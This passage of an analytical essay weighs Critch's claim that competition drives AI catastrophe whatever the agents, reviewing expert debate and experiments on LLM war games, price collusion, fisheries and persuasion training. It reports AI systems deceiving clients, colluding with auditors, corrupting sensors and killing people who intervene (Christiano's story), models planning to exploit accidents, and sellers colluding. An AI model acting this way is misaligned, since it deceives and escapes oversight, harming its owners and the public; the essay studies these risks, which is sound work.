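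Nuclear use depended on the scenario as well as the model. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, though other features of the deadline scenarios may have contributed. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves. No model ever made even a small concession. But the games began in a crisis, so they provide little evidence about whether threats prevent crises.

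Models gave much milder answers to single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varying the country the model was advising. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

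GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so a 2% chance of nuclear use per turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28% of games. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of games. The difference may come from facing an opponent who escalates, as we would expect from the loop, but the built-in accidents and the pressure to win a game could also explain it.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Replacing a model with an identical copy could therefore change the advice. The advice also varied by country. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in what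 those countries threaten to do.

Small changes to the agents can have large effects. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a 14-day war game in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight countries. Telling the model, in fewer than 50 words, to think privately about de-escalation before acting lowered the average escalation score by 57%. Making its output less random lowered the score by up to 48%. Escalation still rose somewhat in all of these versions. In a simpler game described in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models were far less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

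These results count against a strong form of agent-agnosticism, since different models, and even the same model with different instructions, behaved quite differently under similar rules. They are weaker evidence about real wars, because nobody dies in a game and Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable.

### A human in the loop

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for closer coordination to ensure that AI is always under human control, as The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he is quoted as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being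 involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

Version 1b of Flash War would comply with such an agreement, because it involves a human. The agreement would help if that person had the time and authority to doubt the machine, as Petrov did. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He added that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their adversaries, which would leave people on both sides less time.

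An earlier agreement more directly addresses the lack of a way to de-escalate. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. With such a channel, A could tell B that a launch was a mistake. This would help only if B believed it, and a country that had attacked on purpose would also have a strong reason to claim a mistake. In Payne's games, some models planned to exploit their own accidents, for example by using them as cover for a deliberate threat.

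### What the leaders intend

Elster's test for functional explanations does not apply to ordinary deterrence, because leaders keep their weapons ready in order to prevent an attack. That intention would explain their behavior even if deterrence didn't work, as long as they believed it did.

But nobody intends the arms race or the false alarm. Elster could explain the race in the same way as the failed strike, but he would still ask why leaders react as they do, because Richardson's equations only include how strongly they react. Richardson knew this, and said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think."

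The explanation depends on what leaders want and believe, so it also depends on which countries face each other. Britain and France could each destroy the other's cities, but neither builds its forces to deter the other. Critch's claim therefore has to be about states that distrust one another, and even their leaders sometimes deliberate. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, while the United States and Russia continued to deter each other. Those reductions took years to negotiate, whereas a leader responding to an alarm may have only minutes.

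## What happens when the AI systems are aligned

The AI systems in the Production Web run on opaque parameters that their makers tuned for productive business. Suppose someone replaced each one with a system that does what its owner wants, and left the markets, laws and rivals unchanged. If humanity still died out, Critch's process would hardly depend on its agents. Christiano, Shulman and Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, commented on his post that they thought the story would no longer end in extinction.

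### Where the shareholders' money goes

Kosoy read the stories as ordinary cases of misalignment, because the management assistants and DAOs do not serve the people who own them. Critch asked whether she had found a particular decision that betrayed an owner or was inferring misalignment from the bad ending. He said that if she named such a decision, he would try to explain how a well-aligned system could have made it.

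Christiano looked for such a decision by following a single company. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade with the rest of the web and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why it produces and saves so much, but not what it does with the proceeds. He asked when the company would start using its resources against its shareholders if all its machines aim to benefit them. He pointed out that humans also compete and save, and most of what they make ends up as things people want.

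At the end of the story, the AI systems keep building factories and supplying electricity while food and oxygen run out. One reader found this puzzling, because systems working on people's behalf would put the same effort into supplying food and oxygen, and would have warned their companies' boards long before.

He could see two ways to complete the story. Aligned chief executives might hand control to unaligned ones, in which case Kosoy was right. Or they might want to help people but have to reinvest nearly everything to survive. He then wanted to know exactly what they were trading away, since looking after people seemed to take few resources in his savings-rate example.

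Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. Companies usually aim to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting the people who hold them. A company might raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, and an AI system aligned with the company's aim would help it do that. Anyone who assumes the AI systems are aligned therefore has to say whose wishes the systems follow.

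### Leaders with honest advisers

Shulman's argument began with the power of governments. In 2021 he put the annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction.

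If a government's AI is aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, it will tell the leaders that they are going to die along with everyone else. The leaders can then stop a dangerous company at home. Internationally, a handful of powers could force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain with one another and rich enough to absorb a large economic loss and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Shulman compared their motive to the largely selfish fear of nuclear war, not to the altruism that an ideal climate policy would require.

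He allowed for one exception, in which AI lets small firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers can block them. He also saw competition as the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. But he thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk.

His argument requires the AI to be honest and competent, but not perfectly aligned. It also requires leaders to listen while they can still act. In version 1c of the Production Web, governments can no longer shut the companies down without a civil war, and by then an honest warning would come too late.

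Critch answered that there was at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would keep giving up control and safety until humans went extinct against their will, and at most about a 3% chance of a unipolar takeover of the world. He said both figures had fallen significantly over the previous three years because computer scientists were discussing such dangers more openly and governments were putting pressure on the industry. These were personal judgements, and his 2024 estimates were far higher.

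### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought his critics used "aligned" as if a system either is aligned or isn't. He preferred to treat alignment as a quantity, which research can increase without ever making it perfect. A number very close to 1 can behave quite differently from 1. However often one multiplies 1 by itself, the result is 1, but

0.9999<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>.

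Suppose a system has a 0.9999 chance of making an acceptable decision each time. Over a million decisions, it will make about 100 bad ones on average. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it makes no bad ones is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. This equals humanity's chance of survival only if every bad decision is fatal.

Most bad decisions are not fatal. If a fraction *f* of them are, the chance of surviving a million decisions is about e<sup>−100*f*</sup>:

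| Bad decisions that are fatal | Chance of surviving a million decisions |
|---|---|
| All of them | 4 in 10<sup>44</sup> |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

People also learn from failures. If engineers halved the error rate after each bad decision, the system would make about seven bad decisions in a million instead of 100. Competition could weaken this feedback by leaving engineers less time for repairs.

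The assumption that failures are independent is just as doubtful. Suppose a million copies of one program share a flaw that shows up only in certain circumstances, and those circumstances have a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising. The chance of no failure is then 99.99%. The average number of failures is still 100, but if the circumstances arise, all the copies fail at once, and there may be no working copy left to limit the damage. A society that relied on one program would see failures less often, so it would have less chance to learn from them.

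Failures can also cause further failures, which supports Critch's account. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that a faulty system that can copy itself may spread its fault, and that competition may favour systems that have drifted from what people intended. How far either process would go depends on how quickly people notice it.

The 0.9999 could also be the weight that a system gives to its owner's wishes, rather than a probability, and making a million decisions would not reduce that weight. It might shrink if each system designed a successor and passed on only 99.99% of its concern, but 99% would remain after 100 generations. Critch is right that nearly aligned and perfectly aligned systems may behave differently, but his figure doesn't measure how dangerous that difference is.

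Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought the systems in the story had very little of it.

### Two systems that mostly care about people

One commenter offered Critch a more precise example. Two AI systems each value

0.9 × human interests + 0.1 × control of resources.

Training has taught the two systems to play a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither can do better by changing only its own choice. In the commenter's example, each system is mostly aligned, but the only equilibrium is ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable.

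The example is harder to construct than it looks. Let human interests count as 1 if the Earth stays habitable and 0 if it doesn't, and let each system's control of resources be a share between 0 and 1. Suppose either system can make the Earth uninhabitable by competing, and the two split resources equally if both compete or neither does.

| | B holds back | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 0.95, B gets 0.95 | A gets 0, B gets 0.10 |
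| A competes | A gets 0.10, B gets 0 | A gets 0.05, B gets 0.05 |

If B competes, the Earth is lost anyway, so A may as well compete for its half of the resources. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to compete. Holding back is an equilibrium too, because a system that broke a truce would lose 0.90 and gain only 0.05. These systems would destroy the Earth only if they didn't trust each other.

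Even if it takes both systems to bring about ruin, ruin can't be the only equilibrium. Either the first system to compete or the second must do at least half of the damage. That system loses at least 0.45 by competing and gains at most 0.10, so either the truce holds or the second system stays out.

The danger is greater with many systems. Suppose there are a hundred, and the Earth can withstand at most 50 of them competing. If all of them compete, none can save the Earth by stopping alone, so each keeps competing for its hundredth of the resources, even though it values that share at just 0.001. A truce among all hundred would not last, because the first few to break it would do no harm. They might settle with exactly 50 competing, but nothing guarantees it. A slight concern for resources can therefore be disastrous when many systems share the responsibility, although all of them would gain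 from an enforceable limit on competition.

The commenter doubted that advanced systems would behave this way. A system that planned by predicting what people would approve of would not choose a ruinous outcome merely because it was an equilibrium. And a system that bargained badly would probably also be bad at acquiring resources.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds a similar problem among AI systems that partly care about people. A gift to people from one system benefits all the others too, so each prefers that another system give. In equilibrium, a system gives only if every system that cares more has already given all it has.

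In the same model, a little more alignment can make matters worse. In one example, people wastefully halt the arrangement in most situations if the AI has no alignment, in even more if it has a moderate amount, and in none once it passes a threshold. Competition among the AI systems can also increase what people receive, because it affects the price of whatever people supply. The competitive pressure Critch fears can therefore benefit people, as long as they still have something to supply.

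### Satisfying each owner separately

Critch's main reply was that the owners fail to bargain with one another, as in his example of boards that cancel their meetings. Each automated chief executive keeps its own board "locally happy", given the competition. Critch expected companies to deploy a system once it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage. A world economy that kept humans alive would need much more reliable systems, but no single company has a reason to wait for them.

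Christiano called such a chief executive plainly misaligned. A system that takes your property and won't give it back when you ask, or that behaves well only when you can check, is exactly what alignment research tries to prevent. But he agreed that an aligned system might still fail to reach agreements with others.

Part of this dispute depends on how "aligned" is defined. If it only means that the owner approves each step, aligned systems can easily appear in the story, but they are not the ones Christiano had in mind. If every system that contributes to a catastrophe counts as misaligned, then by definition aligned systems can never cause one. Großmann argues that people must judge alignment by a target fixed in advance, since in hindsight they can call almost any harmful result unintended. Christiano's two complaints suggest defining the target as a system that tells its owner what she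 would want to know and returns her resources when she asks.

Even a system that meets this standard will not help if its owner wants the wrong thing. Critch said that in his example of a subculture that puts efficient business first, the members don't mind losing humanity and their technology is aligned with them. This answers Christiano's question about shareholders, because these shareholders get what they want. But the explanation then depends on who the owners are, so it would need evidence that such people come to own the most capable systems.

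The owners need not be so unusual, though. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents working for people with conflicting interests can each act rationally and still do collective harm, much as firms do in tacit collusion or the tragedy of the commons. The ten fishing companies with obedient software are an example. This does not explain why the companies, with such capable software, would not agree on a quota.

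### Aligned AI as a negotiator

Kosoy suggested that people with aligned AI could ask it to design AI that cooperates. Even a system that doesn't yet cooperate would have a reason to rebuild itself as one that does, if it saw some chance that its peers would too. Another commenter imagined many automated chief executives independently warning their boards, proposing an agreement and contacting one another. Shulman thought aligned systems could work out most of the theory of cooperation once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, between the humans developing AI.

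The two boards that dropped their checks already knew that both would be better off keeping them, so knowing what to agree on wasn't enough. An AI system could help more by inspecting the rival's company and reporting only whether its checks were still in place. Each board could then respond to what the other actually did, as cooperation in a repeated game requires.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, describes how this could fail between countries. To verify another country's AI, an inspecting AI would have to examine its code and training data. But the other country would refuse, fearing that the inspector would pass on its secrets. It would want to verify the inspecting AI first, and the inspector's country would refuse for the same reason.

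In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks the outcome with aligned AI systems depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. In one example, neighbouring communities in an arms race all have AI diplomats, which might negotiate peace or might race to make commitments that the others can't undo. A community with a weaker diplomat might also reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing its power later. The co-author was not certain of the answer, and neither side in 2021 had evidence on it.

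### A story in which every machine is misaligned

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), published a week after Critch's post, describes a similar catastrophe in which the misalignment is explicit. Machine-learning systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons. People soon understand so little of what the systems do that they can judge them only by results, and some early systems cheat. For example, an automated financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look fine.

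Engineers respond by penalising fraud that comes to light later and by adding more sensors and audits, including audits of the auditors. This works for a while, but it trains the systems to prevent reports of problems rather than the problems themselves. In the end, machines corrupt the sensors, replace the data with false reports that all is well, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

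Competition matters in this story too, because a country that shut the machines down alone, while people still understood enough to do it, would become militarily irrelevant. Christiano made alignment harder and society more competent in the story than he expected them to be in reality. If honest systems replaced the machines, they would report any corrupted sensor they noticed, and people could investigate while they still had the power to act.

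Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought that each requires misaligned AI systems and people failing to coordinate. He did not find the stories very plausible if either problem was absent or much less severe. Critch replied that he agreed.

This agreement limits how agent-agnostic the process can be. The earlier definition requires the outcome to be likely under pressure for every set of agents in the class *K*. If the outcome is no longer likely when well-aligned systems fill the roles, those systems do not belong in *K*. Critch can still make the substantial claim that competition leads to catastrophe whichever companies, banks or programs take part, as long as the programs fall well short of alignment.

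Shah thought that removing either misalignment or competition would probably prevent the catastrophe, just as removing either the malfunction or the threats would prevent Flash War. If so, competition is a cause too, and not just the setting. He guessed that technical researchers could do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but he thought it mattered more which problem interested them. Critch agreed that interest mattered more.

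### The dispute since 2025

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues reopened the question by arguing that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Davidson finds their argument convincing only where the AI is misaligned or where power ends up with a few people. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

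His economic argument is that if machines do all the work but earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If machines do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever is left. The owners would keep their influence even if most people lost theirs.

Davidson's political argument resembles Shulman's. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could all have truthful assistants, so they would learn if they were about to lose control. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Davidson also doubts that AI would stay half-aligned for long, since people could put millions of very fast systems to work on alignment. These systems would either improve alignment quickly or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which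 is the more familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

Davidson then tried to argue the other side. Companies might be able to build truthful AI but find that customers prefer flattery. They would stop selling systems that raise awkward questions about where AI is leading, and eventually believe their own reassurances. Governments would likewise choose AI that justified their competitive policies. A minority would still want the truth, but it might control less than 1% of the world's wealth. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but he did not consider it a large risk, because employees would have strong reasons to want truthful systems for themselves. The scenario also doesn't show aligned AI causing a disaster, since hardly anyone in it uses aligned AI.

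Kulveit agreed that aligned AI would solve the problem if "aligned" means carrying out humanity's considered wishes. He doubted that AI which merely did what its developer wanted and approved of would be enough, because he expected institutions' AI to be aligned with the institutions themselves rather than with the people nominally in charge. His example was HM Revenue & Customs, which collects taxes in the British king's name although the king has almost no say in them. A state's leaders could similarly stay in place to approve whatever its software had decided.

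One commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, and later kings yielded under threat of a similar fate. This objection weakens the example, but not Kulveit's question about whose wishes a government's AI would follow.

One co-author thought people might give up control even with honest advice. Someone could accept a deal that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI would do as it pleased. Each person who took such a deal would put pressure on the rest. Another co-author conceded that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. Davidson allowed that advisers might warn people that they would die but not warn them enough about a slow loss of influence. Shulman's argument is therefore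 stronger against the risk of extinction than against the risk of disempowerment that leaves people comfortable.

Other arguments concern a mixture of aligned and unaligned systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that systems that don't prioritise power will probably lose influence to those that do, which could threaten catastrophe even if a system is aligned. The co-author who described the AI diplomats made a similar point with a story about monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans represent the monkeys faithfully, but others work only for their own growth. The representatives can't always take part in creating the new wealth. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest land or taxing it heavily, so the monkeys eventually have to sell, and rent then bankrupts them. So it may not be enough to put aligned systems in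 only some of the roles. In 2021, Kosoy suspected that aligned systems would need a significant head start over unaligned ones.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to solve alignment. In the second, those who hand more decisions to AI beat those who hand over fewer, until humans control nothing. He doubts that people who can't agree to pause the development of AI could agree to limit its use. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments because he expects people whose AI represents them faithfully to keep control of their property and power. Another commenter compared AI that stays open to correction to a pair of artificial legs, which take their owner where she wants to go, and other AI to a sedan chair carried by bearers.

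Owners might not keep their aligned systems. One of the co-authors expects safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones, so competition would stop people from using them even once researchers knew how to build them. The process would then be sensitive to alignment, as Shah thought, but also resilient to attempts to introduce it. This would fit Critch's claim that changing one company's AI is not enough. But if aligned systems put their owners at little disadvantage, the pressure to replace them would be weak, and the honesty that Christiano and Shulman counted on might attract customers.

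## Experiments that change the agents and keep the incentives

The dispute over aligned systems is about what different agents would do under the same pressure. Researchers can study this in a simulated market, which, unlike a real economy, they can run repeatedly with different AI models.

A test of Critch's claim needs two parts. In the first, researchers keep the rules and payoffs and replace the agents. If the claim is right, the outcome should change little. In the second, they keep the agents and change the payoffs, and the outcome should change a lot. The second part is needed because ten different models that all overfish a lake may be bad at arithmetic, in which case they would overfish under any payoffs.

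### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) changed the incentives by training each of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes or attention. The model wrote two messages about each of 1,024 products, election candidates or news stories. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, said which message they preferred and why, and the model learned from the winning message. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items for deception and other harms.

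These are the shares of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after the second kind of training:

| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
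| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most dramatic figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of social-media posts. Llama's share fell. Across both kinds of training, the share of flagged outputs rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, it rose in 13 of 20. Only misrepresentation and populism rose for both models under both kinds of training and with both audiences. With only two models tested, the result seems to be agent-agnostic for some harms but not for others.

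Some of the changes are also small. Qwen misrepresented about 9 products in 1,024 before training and 13 to 15 afterwards. Its new sales pitches beat the old ones only 50.1% to 50.5% of the time, so the extra deception brought almost no advantage. Llama improved more, and when El and Zou tested its pitches on real people, participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases.

It is less clear that competition caused the harm. The two drafts came from the same model, so the training involved no rival seller, and a monopolist that tuned its software to please buyers might get the same result. Training a third set of models on drafts picked at random would help separate the effect of picking winning drafts from the effect of extra training. The simulated buyers also chose only once, so when one pitch claimed without basis that a watch case was made of silicone, no buyer could return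 the case and shop elsewhere.

### Sellers that do not undercut

Pricing experiments include rival sellers. Each seller can usually gain by charging slightly less than the others, so competition should push prices down regardless of who sets them.

In price competition between simple learning algorithms, the outcome is nearly agent-agnostic. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven such algorithms in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, using all 28 possible pairings in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices had fallen close to cost in 25 of the pairings.

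Language models did not fit the pattern. They could keep prices well above cost in the same market when they saw the full record of prices and set a new price every round, but prices moved towards cost when they saw only a summary and chose a mix of prices every 25 or 50 rounds. So replacing "the agent" can mean replacing the model or changing what its owner lets it see.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran almost exactly the first half of Critch's experiment. Four sellers each ran on a cheap language model from one of four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek's flash model. All had the same instruction to maximise long-run profit, and they could not communicate. Lee tested eleven combinations of sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds.

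A unit cost 1.00 to supply. The competitive price, at which no seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price, was 1.33. A monopolist that owned all four sellers would charge 2.05. Lee scored each market by its average profit per seller, *π*:

score = (*π* − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08).

The score is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. It is negative when sellers earn less than they would by competing.

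| Sellers | Score | Average price | Runs close to monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 17 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 16 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 5 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 4 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 19 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 4 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 3 of 20 |

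The payoffs were the same in every row, so this result is not agent-agnostic. The GPT sellers scored badly because their prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they competed harder. Replacing two of the four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini sellers raised the score from 24% to 73%, while replacing them with GPT sellers lowered it to −11%.

The differences between the single-model markets are mostly clear, but Lee is less certain about the effects of mixing models. After Lee corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from the average of its component models on the main test.

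Gemini raised prices in mixed markets because it started high and then mostly stopped reacting to rivals. It always opened at 3.00 and came down over about 30 rounds. After that, when a rival newly undercut it, it cut its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. DeepSeek took advantage by charging about six cents less, and it earned more than Gemini. Lee did not let companies switch software, but if they could, they might replace Gemini with the more profitable DeepSeek and end up in a market where everyone earns less.

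*Institutional AI* (2026) found less difference between models. Its sellers chose quantities instead of prices, in pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Lee's summary, mixed pairs colluded about as much as matching ones. Instructing the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. These results are closer to what Critch would expect.

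Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mostly kept the model fixed and changed its circumstances, with ten runs for each condition. Two copies of an open reasoning model, told to value future profits, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level, while two copies told to care only about the present charged the competitive price. These instructions change the agents' goals, so the comparison is not purely a change of incentives. Replacing one of the sellers told to value future profits with a smaller model left the price almost unchanged, at 21% above the competitive level. Replacing it with a simple learning algorithm cut the price to between 2% and 8% above that level.

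Adding sellers changes the incentives more cleanly. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, and conclude that more competitors break up collusion. However, they calculate all these percentages from 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. In Lee's market, which has the same costs and demand, the competitive price with four sellers is 1.33. Their four-seller price of 1.63 is about 23% above that, much the same markup as with two. The extra sellers did make it harder to settle on a price. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average and four took 542, while five had not settled after 1,000.

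### Sharing a fishery

In GovSim, a 2024 experiment, groups of language-model agents shared a fishery or another renewable resource. Only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models on a version of the fishery in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*.

Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. An agent that can't cover 7 tons a round from its catch or savings starves and leaves the game. The group needs 35 tons a round and can safely take 50, so everyone can survive all twelve rounds. Each model played all five agents in each of five runs.

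All five agents survived in all five runs with GPT-5.4 Mini, in four with GPT-5.4 Nano, and in three with each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Qwen models and Mistral Small 4. They never all survived with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Mistral Large 3. The Haiku agents overfished in every round, and their games ended after 2.6 rounds on average. The Mistral Large agents never overfished, and their lake lasted all twelve rounds in every run, but only 1.6 of the five survived on average because the others caught too little. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models in the middle, but the gap between none and all five is hard to attribute to chance, so the agents clearly matter here.

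The models looked more alike when fish became scarce. When the lake's limit fell to 65 tons, a group could still survive by saving early, but seven of the eight models never kept everyone alive. When it fell to 56 tons, no model kept everyone alive. The lake then yields only 28 tons a round and the five agents together need 35, so no pattern of fishing can keep them all alive, whatever their incentives. The shortage explains this last result, even though it may look agent-agnostic.

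Rehm also kept the same models and changed the rules by letting the agents write and vote on binding laws. In the lake that stayed at 100 tons, everyone survived in 75% of runs, up from 52.5%, but the gain is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect of changing the rules also depended on the model, with Haiku going from no successes to four and Mistral Small falling from three to one.

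### Copying whoever earns more

Neither Lee nor Rehm lets anyone change models during a run, so their experiments leave out the selection and imitation that could make different agents converge. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added imitation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as code for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited.

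In one game, each of *n* players either keeps one unit or puts it into a fund, which then doubles and pays out equally to everyone. A contributor gets back 2/*n* of that unit and so loses 1 − 2/*n*. This loss grows with the size of the group, from half a unit with four players to 0.97 of a unit with 64.

When each model played only against itself, the models differed. In the fund game, groups of selfish Gemini strategies still did fairly well, while groups of selfish GPT strategies did almost as badly as possible. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of someone who earned more. After 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 simulations, the groups had achieved these shares of the possible benefit:

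| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, 81% to 91% of users ended up with selfish strategies. GPT's were the most common in the first two games and Claude's in the third. This result supports Critch more strongly than the pricing or fishery experiments do, because imitation led to a poor outcome even though the models had behaved differently on their own and no single model's strategies were the most common in every game.

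But all three models were always available to copy. In the fund game, selfish GPT strategies spread to 65% of users, so the outcome may have depended on the most selfish strategy available. Willis and colleagues also assume that users copy success without brand loyalty or switching costs. Their simulation shows where such copying would lead, but it doesn't measure how much real users would copy.

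*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running both halves of the experiment. It tested six models in every match-up on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar social dilemmas. With no added rules, every model acted selfishly throughout. The same models cooperated much more when they could sign contracts or hand their decisions to a mediator.

A contract changes the payoffs much as a penalty did for the two boards, except that the money goes to the other player. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

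Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection, in which more successful models became more common. Selection increased cooperation under contracts and the other added rules, whereas in the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied, imitation spread selfishness. So competition among agents can favour cooperation or selfishness, depending on what the rules reward.

These results fit Critch's claim well, but only for a narrow class of agents. The models had selfish goals and mostly reasoned about their own payoffs, so replacing one model with another did not change the motive. Christiano's objection is about agents with a different motive. Researchers could test it by giving each agent a simulated owner who would be harmed by the collective outcome, then checking whether the agent warned the owner and followed new instructions.

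### Many copies of one agent

In Rehm's fishery, one model plays every agent. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another GovSim experiment that does this on purpose, so that differences in ability don't confound the results. This is a sensible control, but overfishing by five copies of one model would be weak evidence that a different model would overfish too.

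Lee's sellers are an extreme example. Gemini opened at 3.00 all 220 times it played, and Claude always opened at 2.50. We learn no more about other models from Gemini's 220 identical openings than we would from one. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. Someone who saw only those four markets might have concluded that the rules lead to a price of 3.00.

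Statisticians have a formula for this problem. If the behaviour of any two agents in a group of *n* has a correlation of *ρ*, the group provides about as much information about agents in general as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. With *ρ* = 0.5, a hundred agents count as about two. With *ρ* = 1, they count as one.

Using models from different developers helps, but perhaps less than hoped. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The largest and most accurate models had the most strongly correlated errors. Models from different developers have probably also learned from many of the same economics textbooks, so if they all avoid a price war, they may be applying what those textbooks teach about price wars.

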